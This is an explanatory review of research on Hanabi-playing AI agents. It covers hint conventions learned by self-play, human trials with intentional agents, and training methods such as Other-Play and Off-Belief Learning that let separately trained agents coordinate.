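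Full's shortcut misses some of the information in a partner's choice of hint. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. A player holds a red 1 and a blue 1, and only the red stack has been started. His partner says "blue", though "1" would also have pointed to the blue card. He can infer that the blue card is playable, and also that he has an unplayable 1 somewhere, since otherwise his partner could have said "1". Full would play the blue card but would not infer that it holds an unplayable 1, because it does not take into account the hints its partner could have given instead.

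Before bringing in people, Eger and colleagues had the agents play one another. Every pairing played the same 10,000 shuffles under partial scoring. These are the average scores:

| | With Outer | With Intentional | With Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Intentional | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Full | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Two Intentional agents score slightly lower than two Outer agents. Each gives hints that suggest a play, but neither will play a card until it is certain the card is playable, so the game stalls. Replacing one of them with a Full agent adds two points, because Full interprets hints exactly as Intentional means them, and two Full agents score highest.

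Full and Outer play very badly together because Full interprets Outer's random hints as requests, while Full's hints often give Outer too little information to act on. Full therefore scores 17.1 with a partner that shares its assumptions and 6.9 with one that doesn't, so its performance with a person was hard to predict.

### The trial with people

Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and a board-game forum on Reddit. Of the 224 players, 148 said they played board or card games "very often". They played in a web browser and knew that their partner was a program. The software picked one of the three agents at random for each person's first game and didn't reveal which. It also picked one of five fixed deck orders, so that the groups would face similar cards. In the first game, 79 people played with Outer, 73 with Intentional and 72 with Full.

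Based on the simulations, people who give and read hints as Full does should do best with Full, a little worse with Intentional and very badly with Outer. People who play like Outer should do about equally well with Outer and Intentional and very badly with Full.

The first games fell in between. People scored highest on average with Intentional, then with Full, then with Outer. By the usual standard, Intentional's leads over Outer (p < 0.0001) and Full (p = 0.03) were statistically significant, but Full's lead over Outer was not (p = 0.07). Scores with Full were more spread out. The most common scores were slightly higher than with Intentional, but many people did much worse.

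The most likely explanation is that people read intentions into hints, as Full does, but don't always give hints that Full would interpret correctly. If a person hints at some cards only to pass on information, Full will play one of them, while Intentional would wait. So at first, people benefited from a partner whose hints made sense to them, but a partner that also tried to interpret people's hints added risk.

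After the first game, people could play as many more as they liked, each with a randomly chosen agent and a new shuffle. Over all 1,211 games, Full did significantly better than Outer and was no longer distinguishable from Intentional. Eger and colleagues noticed that people improved slightly with Full and got worse with Outer. They suggest that players came to expect purposeful hints, and that Outer violated this expectation.

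That is plausible, but the later games are weaker evidence. They include only people who chose to keep playing, and they no longer used the five fixed decks. Games by the same person also aren't independent, and the paper reports no adjustment for this.

Eger and colleagues report a data set of 224 participants and 1,211 games, but the public records that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed in 2026 contain 228 participants and 2,040 games. Neither group explains the difference, but the website probably kept recording games after the 2017 analysis. Only 190 of the original 224 participants agreed to the release of their data, so if the public files exclude the others, at least 38 of the 228 participants and 829 of the games must have been added later. The project's download page, *Hanabi – User Interface and AIs*, lists over 2,000 games from 240 players.

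In the larger set, the median participant played two games, while two people made 53% of all the plays by humans, so an average over all the plays mostly describes those two. Even so, the average under strict scoring varied widely between partners, from 2.9 points with Outer to 12.1 with Intentional.

### What made the difference?

Because the software assigned partners at random, the first games are good evidence that the type of partner caused the difference in scores, but weaker evidence about which of the partner's behaviors mattered. Intentional chooses hints and discards differently from Outer, and it stops hinting when it has nothing useful to suggest. Hints probably account for most of the gain, since a human partner has to interpret them, but better discards could have added points without any communication. Testing an agent with Intentional's hints and Outer's discards would have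 separated the two effects.

Full and Intentional differ only in how they read hints, so the comparison between them is much cleaner. It is also the comparison in which the more elaborate agent did worse in the first games.

The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a particular partner is like. The programmers supplied both the list of things Alice may want and her prediction of what Bob will do. If Bob ignores three hints in a row, she will predict the same reaction to the fourth. The rules worked because they described fairly well the way many people play. Eger and colleagues suggested that a later agent could learn its predictions from the recorded games and keep the rest of the method.

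### How people rated their partners

After the first game, participants rated how much they had enjoyed playing with the agent, how good it was and how intentional its play seemed. People who thought an agent's play was more intentional also tended to enjoy playing with it more (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement) and to think it more skilful (0.52).

Eger and colleagues take this as further evidence that people prefer agents that act with a purpose. However, participants answered after seeing their scores, so a good score could have made the same agent seem purposeful, skilful and fun, producing much the same correlations.

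People may have liked Full for more than its results. Among those who scored between 13 and 18 points, 10 of the 14 who played with Full rated their enjoyment at 3 or more out of 5, compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional. The groups are small, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). Selecting people by score also removes some of the benefit of random assignment, since players who reach 13 points with Full may differ from those who do so with Intentional.

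NC State's press release, *Making AI 'Intentional'*, quotes Martens as saying that people found Full more fun and more intentional than any of the other programs. The paper concludes only that people perceived Full as better "in some cases", and its figures support no more than that.

### Reading a partner's hesitation

In *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players*, Eger, Martens and colleagues (2021) returned to the weaker half of the design, how the agent interprets a person's hints. They describe two versions of the agent, which both treat a person's actions as evidence of a plan but interpret them differently. They also report two experiments, one on the agents' own intentional behaviour and one on how they interpret the information they receive. Separating the two makes sense because, in 2017, giving purposeful hints helped from the start but interpreting people's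 hints did not.

The 2021 agent can also use the time a person takes to act, one of the leaks that software could have blocked. A good score that relied on timing would be weaker evidence of how well the agent reads a person's moves.

Most pauses also aren't communicative in Grice's sense. A player who hesitates because she is thinking does not intend her partner to learn anything from it. An agent that uses her hesitation infers something about her state of mind, much as a doctor infers an illness from a cough. This may well make the agent a better partner, but reading hesitation is a different skill from working out what she meant by a hint.

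### Which partner seems human?

In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) asked people whether they thought their partner was a person.

They compared two agents. One used implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of her words, so its hints were meant to convey more than the colours or numbers they named. The other chose the hint that would minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain its partner would still be about his cards. In the example above, the entropy-minimising agent would tell Bob "red", because that leaves the fewest possible hands. The implicature agent would have reason to prefer "2", which leaves Bob less certain about his hand but suggests the right move.

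In 246 completed surveys, 41% of the people who played with the implicature agent thought it was human, compared with 24% of those who played with the other agent. If about half the surveys came from each group, the difference of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so an effect is likely but its size is uncertain.

The finding fits the 2017 trial, where people also responded better to hints that suggested an action than to hints chosen for the information they carried. But it is based on people's impressions, and an agent could seem human simply by making fewer baffling moves. People also readily see purpose in an agent's moves. About a quarter of those who played with the entropy agent took it for a person, although it chose its hints without predicting what they would do next.

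## Experiments with agents trained by playing with copies of themselves

Eger and colleagues had to specify what their agent tried to get its partner to do and how it predicted the partner would react. An agent trained by self-play has to learn both from experience. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a high reward, which in Hanabi is the team's score. Usually one neural network chooses each player's moves, using only what that player can see.

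### How a hint becomes a signal

An untrained network moves more or less at random. Suppose Alice happens to say "red" when Bob's newest card is playable, and Bob happens to play it. The team scores a point, so training makes Alice slightly more likely to say "red" when she sees that Bob's newest card is playable, and Bob slightly more likely to play his newest card when he hears "red".

As Bob plays more often in response to the hint, the team gains more when Alice gives it at the right moment, and as she does that more reliably, it becomes safer for Bob to play. Over many games the coincidence can turn into a convention, although nobody told the network that a hint could be a request. Bob's newest card doesn't have to be red for this to work, and if the coincidence had involved "blue" and his oldest card, the pair might have settled on that instead.

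Self-play training can also stall. Bard and colleagues trained their Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent (ACHA) 50 times for the two-player game with the same settings. About a third of the runs were stuck below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving.

### Why exploration garbles the message

To find better moves, a learning agent must sometimes try moves other than the one it currently rates highest. In the most common scheme, it makes a random move with a small probability ε and its preferred move otherwise. This is a problem when moves are also messages, because a random move carries no message and the partner can't tell which moves were random.

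Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how random exploration affects the partner's inference. If Alice has *n* legal moves and picks one at random with probability ε, she gives a particular hint with probability (1 − ε) + ε/*n* when her policy prefers it, and with probability ε/*n* when it doesn't. Bob therefore can't fully rule out the situations in which she would have preferred another move.

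Exploration does little harm to common messages but makes rare ones hard to establish. Say ε is 0.1 and Alice has 20 legal moves, the most a player can have in a two-player game. If her policy uses a hint for something that is true half the time, Bob can be 99% sure of it when he gets the hint. If her policy reserves the hint for something that is true only 1% of the time, he must weigh 0.01 × 0.905 against 0.99 × 0.005, which leaves him only 65% sure.

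### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to get around this. They distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, which would be just as informative if a random agent had given it. The second is what a partner can learn from the player's choice of this move over the others.

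The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) calculates the second level explicitly. It works as if the team had a coach who can see the table but nobody's hand. Because the right move for Alice depends on Bob's cards, the coach gives her instructions that list one move for every hand Bob might have. Alice looks at his hand and makes the move listed for it. Bob knows the instructions too, so when he sees her move, he can rule out every hand for which they list a different one.

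In symbols, let *f* be what the acting player privately sees, B(*f*) the public belief (the probability of *f* given only what everyone knows), π the instructions and *u* the move. The updated belief is:

P(*f* | *u*) ∝ B(*f*) if π(*f*) = *u*, and 0 otherwise.

This is the pragmatic listener's step in the Rational Speech Acts model, with a speaker whose policy the listener knows exactly.

Suppose everyone knows that Bob's oldest card is red, and his newest card could be any of four cards. Only the two 1s are playable.

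| Bob's newest card | Belief before | Alice's instruction | Belief after "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 30% | Say "red" | 75% |
| Green 1 | 10% | Say "red" | 25% |
| White 4 | 40% | Discard | 0% |
| Blue 5 | 20% | Say "5" | 0% |

Alice says "red" and points to Bob's oldest card. The hint's literal meaning tells Bob nothing new, but it raises his belief that his newest card is playable from 40% to 100%. If Alice had discarded a card instead, Bob would have learned that his newest card was the white 4. If the instructions had also listed "red" for the white 4, the hint would have raised his belief only to 50%.

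The players all calculate the same public belief, so they don't need to reason about what Bob thinks Alice thinks. BAD also lets them explore without making their messages harder to interpret. It picks the instructions partly at random, but using a random seed the players share, so Bob always knows which instructions Alice is following. When she tries a new use for "red", he interprets it the new way immediately. If he has already learned to play cards he believes are playable, the new code can succeed the first time they try it.

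Two players can hold about 62 trillion combinations of hands at the start of a game, so BAD has to approximate. It stores a separate probability for each card, as if the cards were nearly independent, and updates these using a random sample of possible hands.

After 16.3 billion training steps, the best agent averaged 24.17 points in two-player games under partial scoring and 23.92 under strict scoring, with perfect scores in 58.6% of games. Foerster and colleagues also trained an ordinary network that had a memory but received only beliefs based on literal content. It averaged 23.92 under partial scoring, with perfect scores in 47.5% of games. Calculating the second level explicitly helped, but the ordinary network also did very well and probably learned much of the same kind of inference without being given the rule.

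### What BAD's hints came to mean

One convention linked color hints to the partner's newest card. When an agent hinted red or yellow, its partner played that card on the next move more than 80% of the time. After a white or blue hint, the partner discarded it more than 25% of the time. The agent also sometimes played a card that didn't fit, apparently as a signal to its partner.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these agents mostly play and discard their newest card anyway. A better test is how close the players' beliefs came to their actual hands. Foerster and colleagues compared beliefs based only on card counts and the literal content of hints with beliefs that also accounted for why the partner chose each move. The second kind had about 40% less uncertainty, which the researchers interpret as the share of information the agents passed through conventions.

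David Wu, who wrote the hand-coded Hanabi program FireFlower, looked through some of the games and found subtler messages. BAD discards its newest card by default, so when that card is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card, its partner almost always warns it immediately. Almost any other move by the partner therefore implies that the card is safe to lose. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although this wasn't immediately useful.

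### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster's own method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), solves the exploration problem with less computation. Alice's moves during training may be random, so the software also shows Bob the move she would have made without exploring, and Bob learns to interpret that one. After training, Alice stops exploring, so the two moves are always the same and Bob no longer needs the extra information. SAD's network has a memory and must learn what a partner's moves imply, because the method doesn't calculate beliefs explicitly.

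The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny game. Two players each receive one of two cards, the first player acts, and the second player sees that action before responding. They can always get 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first player's action reveals that player's card. Ordinary learners averaged about 9.5 points, while learners that also saw their partner's preferred action averaged 9.97.

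In two-player Hanabi, the best SAD agent averaged 24.08 under strict scoring. It was also trained to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, safe to discard or not known to be either. SAD's central idea, showing an agent its partner's preferred move, added little to this score. Over 13 training runs without the prediction task, SAD averaged 23.87, compared with 23.83 for Hu and Foerster's closest baseline, which never saw that move. The idea made no difference with three players and helped most with five, where SAD averaged 22.06 and the baseline 21.18. Even SAD's best five-player agent, at 23.01, scored well below programs that use the hat-guessing code.

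### Searching during play

The agents described so far choose each move directly from what they have learned, without looking ahead. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, added search during the game. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a blueprint, a policy that all the players have agreed on.

In the simpler version, only Alice searches:

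1. She keeps a list of the hands she could be holding. After each of Bob's moves, she removes every hand for which the blueprint would have told him to do something else.
2. For each move she could make, she simulates many games using hands from the list. Both players follow the blueprint after that move.
3. She makes the move with the best average result, unless it beats the blueprint's choice by less than 0.05 points.

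Alice therefore picks a hint by working out what Bob will do after it. Eger and colleagues' agent does this too, but it uses a handwritten prediction instead of the simulations.

If Bob searched too, his moves would no longer follow the blueprint, and Alice would draw false conclusions from them. Lerer and colleagues got poor results when they let players search independently. In the full version, each player repeats the partner's search exactly, with the same random numbers, for every hand the partner might have seen. There can be nearly 10 million such hands, so the players wait until later moves have narrowed them down. If a search isn't yet possible, the player whose turn it is follows the blueprint.

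These are the best two-player results from 2018 and 2019 under strict scoring. Rainbow is a standard learning method developed for Atari video games. Its Hanabi version stores only the last move.

| Agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 2.5% |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 15.1% |
| BAD | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| SAD | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| SAD, one player searching | 24.53 | 71.1% |
| SAD, both players searching | 24.61 | 75.5% |

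Very experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best human pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games if they aimed for them, but nobody had reliable statistics to check this. Scores had little room to improve, since some shuffles make 25 points impossible. A 2021 search method raised the record only to 24.62, according to the list of results in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022).

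### Rewarding an agent for informing its partner

All of these agents learned to communicate only because it raised the score. Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, 2021) added a separate reward for communicating, hoping that agents would share more of the information their partners needed.

The agent, Alice, estimates what her partner, Bob, believes about his own cards. She can't do this exactly, because Bob can see her cards and she can't. She assumes that she has the hand she thinks most likely, then works out what Bob could conclude from that hand, the hints he has received and the cards on the table. She gets a bonus if her move brings this estimate closer to the cards he really has. With several partners, the bonus depends on the one whose estimated belief improves most.

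The researchers trained their agents for 100 million steps and compared them with Rainbow. Giving an agent estimates of its own hand and its partner's beliefs didn't improve its scores. Adding the bonus did, by about two points with five players. Knowing a partner's beliefs apparently didn't help much until the agent also had a direct incentive to change them.

However, the bonus rewards accuracy even when it isn't useful. For example, Alice earns it for helping Bob identify a card that he won't be able to play for ten turns. The estimates also use only the literal content of hints. In the BAD example, Bob learned from "red" that his newest card was playable, but the hint would earn no bonus here because its literal content gave him no new information. Fuchs and colleagues therefore show that rewarding literal informativeness can help, but they provide little evidence about conventions.

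### What happened when agents changed partners

Bard and colleagues paired the agents from their ten best two-player ACHA runs with one another. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of the others.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same with SAD. They trained four network designs with three random seeds each, producing 12 agents. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another, or 3.02 without the worst agent. Much simpler programs score higher than these mixed pairs. Internal, a handwritten agent that often repeats hints because it doesn't track what its partner knows, averages about 10 with a copy of itself.

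The agents failed because they had learned different codes. One of the SAD agents used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Suppose Alice sees that Bob's first card is worthless and gives the hint. Bob plays his second card, which she said nothing about, and the team probably loses a life. This happens even though both players understand the hint's literal content and agree that it is an instruction.

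Such clashes are likely because the five colours are as interchangeable as the signals in Lewis's game. Foerster and colleagues report that all their best agents used two colours to mean "play your newest card". There are ten ways to choose two colours out of five, so if every pair were equally likely, two runs would end up with the same pair only 10% of the time. The meanings of the other three colours would also have to match.

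An agent that infers a lot from its partner's moves is especially vulnerable to a partner who plays differently than it expects. If Alice follows instructions other than the ones Bob assumes, his update may rule out his real hand and leave him certain of something false. When Bard and colleagues paired ACHA with SmartBot, a handwritten program that reasons about its partner's moves, SmartBot kept crashing because it was written on the assumption that some of ACHA's moves would never happen. With simple fixes, the pair still scored zero points.

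### When separate runs do agree

Some agents avoid this collapse. Hu and colleagues found that SAD agents with the extra prediction task averaged 17.65 with one another. They think the task encourages agents to rely more on literal information. A SAD agent that Hu and Foerster had released averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. The 2.52 figure comes from agents that also differed in network design, which may explain part of the gap. The question is still open, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust coordination methods are to implementation details.

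Separately trained Rainbow agents follow almost the same conventions. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five agents separately and found that they averaged 18.6 points with copies of themselves and 18.8 with one another. Bard and colleagues had noticed that Rainbow agents mostly hint at numbers, usually to show that the newest card is playable, and don't seem to give particular colours a special meaning. They suggest that the agents' short memory leaves them fewer strategies to choose from.

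This could mean that Rainbow had found a natural way to play that other sensible partners would understand. Canaan and colleagues tested this by pairing the five agents with seven handwritten ones, and the average scores were only 3.7 to 4.7. Two of the handwritten agents play so recklessly that they score about zero with any partner, but without them the averages are still only 5.2 to 6.5. The other five handwritten agents score between 11.8 and 17.2 when paired with one another.

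The Rainbow agents scored highest, at around 8 points, with the two competent partners that play a card when they are at least 60% sure it is playable. That makes sense if Rainbow tends to hint at playable cards without fully identifying them, since a more cautious partner would wait for a second hint. But Canaan and colleagues didn't establish whether the Rainbow agents mainly misled their partners or misread them.

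### Are the codes more than a private cipher?

Self-play experiments have shown that agents can learn both to signal and to interpret signals from the team's score alone, without human examples. BAD's use of "red" for a card that may not be red is hard to explain in any other way. But a high score doesn't show whether an outsider could work out what the signals mean, because agents get the same reward for signals that only they understand.

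Wu's comments on BAD suggest that people could partly understand its conventions. Besides the special uses of "red" and "yellow", BAD often pointed directly to the newest card to show that it was playable, much as people do. Wu found only a few hints really strange, and noted that the conventions could in principle have changed with the turn number, which would have made them almost impossible to follow. However, this is one expert's impression of a small number of games, and he could look at the agent's beliefs while he studied them, whereas a new partner would have to understand the hints during play.

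Another experiment by Canaan and colleagues shows that an agent can learn to read signals without learning to give them. They trained a Rainbow agent with IGGI, a handwritten agent that prefers to hint at playable cards but plays a card only when it is certain. The Rainbow agent averaged 11.0 with IGGI and 0.4 with a copy of itself. The researchers suggest that it learned to trust every hint as a sign of a playable card, because IGGI's hints usually were, but never learned to avoid giving misleading hints, because IGGI never acted on them. Two copies of the agent would therefore mislead each other. Self-play prevents this mismatch because the same network both gives the hints and acts on them, but it doesn't train the network to give hints that other partners can understand.

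## Training methods for agents that must work with strangers

To train an agent to use a code that strangers would also arrive at, a designer has to decide which conventions strangers can be expected to share. Training methods differ mainly in how designers make that choice.

In 2020 Hu and colleagues framed the problem as zero-shot coordination. Designers building agents for the same game can agree on a training method, but they train their agents separately, and the agents then play together without practising first. Self-driving cars from different firms face a similar problem when they meet in unfamiliar traffic situations. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method.

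### Other-Play: conventions that don't depend on names

The same paper introduced a method called Other-Play, which it explains with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because it scores higher. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two separately trained agents match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if they both choose it they score 0.9 points every time.

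Other-Play finds such choices by changing what the agent tries to maximise:

- Self-play: choose π to maximise J(π¹, π²).
- Other-Play: choose π to maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over every φ in Φ.

J is the expected score, and π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy. Φ is the set of symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with the labels swapped. Hanabi's symmetries are the ways of shuffling its five colours, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 of them. In practice, the software shuffles the colours separately for each player at the start of every training game, so what Alice sees as blue may look white to Bob.

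*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a code that colour shuffling removes, in which "blue" tells a partner to play the leftmost card. In self-play this works every time. When the software shuffles Bob's colours, Alice's "blue" could reach him as any of the five colours, so it has the intended effect in only one game out of five. The code then earns too little reward, and the agents stop using it during training.

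Number hints are unaffected, because swapping 1s with 5s would change the game. A colour hint that means "play the card I'm pointing to" is also unaffected, because Alice points to the same card whatever colour Bob takes it to be.

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other rule they could both settle on would score higher. The proof assumes that designers can't tell the symmetric options apart, but people often can, for example by picking out the leftmost lever.

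The researchers added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without the extra task of predicting whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents of each version, again varying the network design and the random seed.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
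| SAD + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and prevented most of the collapse in cross-play scores. The prediction task alone prevented slightly more of the collapse, and combining the two worked best. Without the prediction task, Other-Play agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks began to develop different strategies.

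Those differences were possible because a code can be arbitrary in ways other than its colour names. One Other-Play agent took every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That is as hard to guess as the "blue" code, but shuffling the colours doesn't change it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) tries to address more of these cases by learning equivalences beyond relabelling. Five agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 23.59 points with partners whose policies had been transformed in these ways.

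### Off-Belief Learning: conventions that follow from literal content

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, OBL, that starts with an agent that has no conventions and adds them one step at a time, instead of removing arbitrary codes from self-play.

In self-play, Alice's use of a hint and Bob's interpretation of it change together, so an accidental pattern can become a convention. Off-belief learning (OBL) breaks this loop by having Bob interpret all past moves as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had chosen them, regardless of the policy his partner actually used. For future moves, he assumes that both players will follow π₁, the policy being trained.

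The method is defined in terms of *h*, which is everything a player has seen, and τ, which is a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards.

- The belief, B₀(τ | *h*), is the probability of τ given *h* if π₀ chose all the past moves.
- The value of a move, Q(*a* | *h*), is the average, over histories drawn from B₀, of the immediate reward for *a* plus the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁.

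The new policy picks moves with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). When T is small, it nearly always picks the move with the highest value.

For level 1, the base policy π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player is as likely to say "red" about a red 4 as about a red 2, so Bob learns only the hint's literal content, that the card is red. Any other base policy that ignores hidden information would have the same effect.

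Training for Hanabi works like this:

1. Copies of π₀ play many games, and a belief network learns to predict a player's hand from what that player has seen.
2. Agents then play with the current version of π₁. Whenever Alice moves, the software draws an invented hand for her from the belief network and makes the same move in a copy of the game in which she holds that hand.
3. In the copy, Bob replies as π₁ would.
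4. The learning target for Alice's move is its reward in the copy, plus the reward for Bob's reply, plus the highest value that the network predicts for her next turn there.

The real game continues with the real cards, but only to supply realistic situations. Suppose Alice has come to say "red" whenever Bob's newest card is playable, even though the hint points to a different card. Bob would gain by playing his newest card in the real game. In the copies, however, the belief network supplies that card, so it is playable no more often than the hint's literal content implies, and Bob never learns the code.

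Giving an ordinary learning agent the literal probabilities as an extra input isn't enough. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents would still develop conventions, and the probabilities would then no longer describe what the players knew.

### The red card, level by level

In the earlier example, Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red, and only a red 2 would fit on the stack.

A level 1 Bob gives his card a 2/9 chance of being playable. Playing it in the copies of the game would usually lose a life, so he normally waits for a second hint. A level 1 Alice knows that he will wait, and that a second hint would get a red 2 played but not a red 4. She therefore says "red" more often when the card is playable, although neither player treats this as a signal.

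At level 2, the level 1 policy replaces π₀. Bob now estimates how likely a level 1 Alice would have been to say "red" about each card, much as the pragmatic listener does in the Rational Speech Acts model. Alice knows he will do this, so she can often skip the second hint. She also has a new reason not to say "red" about a red 4, because Bob might play it, and that makes the hint stronger evidence at level 3.

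The probabilities below for levels 2 and 3 are invented to show how the belief grows.

| Bob's level | Who he assumes gave the hint | Chance of "red" if playable | Chance of "red" if not | His belief that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random player | Same for both | Same for both | 22% |
| 2 | A level 1 player | 30% | 5% | 63% |
| 3 | A level 2 player | 60% | 1% | 94% |

The convention "red means play" comes from the hint's literal content and Alice's wish to see the card played, without anyone choosing it, so another pair with the same starting point should reach it too. OBL is based on the expectation that strangers will share whatever follows, step by step, from the rules.

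Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution. No moves follow the last turn, so the belief alone determines the value of every move there. Those values determine what π₁ does on the last turn, which determines the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Two designers who compute a level separately therefore get the same policy. The proof assumes that players move one at a time and that the network learns the values exactly, which real networks don't.

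### What the levels scored

These are two-player averages over five training runs, under strict scoring. The Other-Play agents use the same network design as OBL, plus the prediction task.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |

Level 1 agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) infer nothing from a partner's choice of hint, yet they score nearly 21 points, about the same as Rainbow does with its conventions. The next three levels add about three points in total. Separately trained OBL agents play together almost as well as copies of the same agent do. OBL's advantage over Other-Play is larger with three players, where level 4 averages 23.02 in cross-play and Other-Play averages 17.36.

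Hu and colleagues call level 1 "grounded" because it relies only on information that the rules guarantee. Both the colour and the number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. For about another 28%, only the number was known, and inspection showed that those cards were safe whatever their colour, as any 1 is at the start of a game. Higher levels play fewer fully identified cards.

A grounded agent can still communicate. A level 1 agent chooses hints based on what its partner will do with the facts, but it never considers why its partner picked a particular hint.

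### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. Like OBL, it starts with a random player, called level 0. Level 1 learns to play as well as possible with level 0, level 2 with level 1, and so on. Each level assumes that its partner has played one level below it and will continue to, whereas OBL assumes this only about the partner's past moves.

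The OBL paper illustrates the difference with a small game. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or take 1 point and end the game.

Self-play agents used the light as a code. When separately trained agents were paired, they got 10 points about half the time, when their codes matched, and lost 10 the other half, when their codes differed. OBL level 1 agents removed the barrier to show their partner the pet, and got 5 points with every partner. Agents trained to suit a random partner ended the game, since showing the pet to someone who guesses at random achieves nothing. At higher levels of this training, agents left the barrier in place and adopted arbitrary light codes.

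In this game, OBL's higher levels also began to differ between runs, because small errors in rare situations grew from level to level. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on a miniature version of Hanabi with a similar structure, in which there are two equally good codes and a safe fallback.

The Other-Play paper describes trying K-level reasoning in Hanabi and giving up on it. The usual procedure trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it and then starts the next. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got the method to work by training all the levels together for 24 hours, with each one practising against the latest version of the level below.

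| Level 5 agent | One level at a time | All levels together |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play with other level 5 agents | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| With the level 4 agent from its own run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| With level 4 agents from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games lost on a third failed play, own level 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Games lost on a third failed play, other level 4 | 19.8% | 0.6% |

An agent that trains with a frozen partner can learn that partner's quirks and treat them as signals. A partner that is still learning changes its habits and plays more randomly early on, so its moves carry less information beyond their literal content. Cui and colleagues tested this by training belief networks to guess hidden cards from the moves of level 1 agents. The networks' error was higher with a mixture of versions from different stages of training (1.70) than with the finished version alone (1.58). The failure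 in 2020 therefore came at least partly from the training schedule rather than the idea.

Level 1 of K-level reasoning averages only about 4 points in self-play, compared with nearly 21 for OBL level 1, although both interpret earlier hints literally. The K-level agent learns to use the facts in hints but gains little from giving hints, because its training partner ignores them. However, K-level reasoning needs neither a list of symmetries nor software that can restart the game from an invented hand.

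### Training with many different partners

A designer can also train an agent with a range of partners so that it learns to cope with several sets of conventions. Cui and colleagues did this on a small scale by training one more agent with all the K-level agents at once, giving most weight to the top two levels. It averaged 23.29 in cross-play, about a point more than level 5. It also did slightly better than level 5 when paired with an agent that preferred number hints and with one that preferred colour hints.

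Researchers sometimes produce a pool of deliberately different policies and then train one agent to play well with all of them. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) object that the pool helps with people only if it contains policies close to the ones people prefer, which nothing guarantees. They also object that the agent has to work out during play which kind of partner it has, while a human partner may be changing their own play to suit the agent.

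The second objection is serious in Hanabi, because each attempt to learn what a partner means can use up an information token or lose a life. Bard and colleagues proposed giving an agent ten games to observe before it joined a team, which would ease the problem, but zero-shot coordination doesn't allow any observed games.

### Instructions in plain language

People who are about to play together often tell each other what they are going to do, and Hu and Sadigh built a training method around this. Experienced players commonly use colour hints for playable cards and number hints for cards worth saving, but the reverse works equally well. An agent can't work out from symmetry or reasoning which convention a partner will use, so the designer states the convention in writing.

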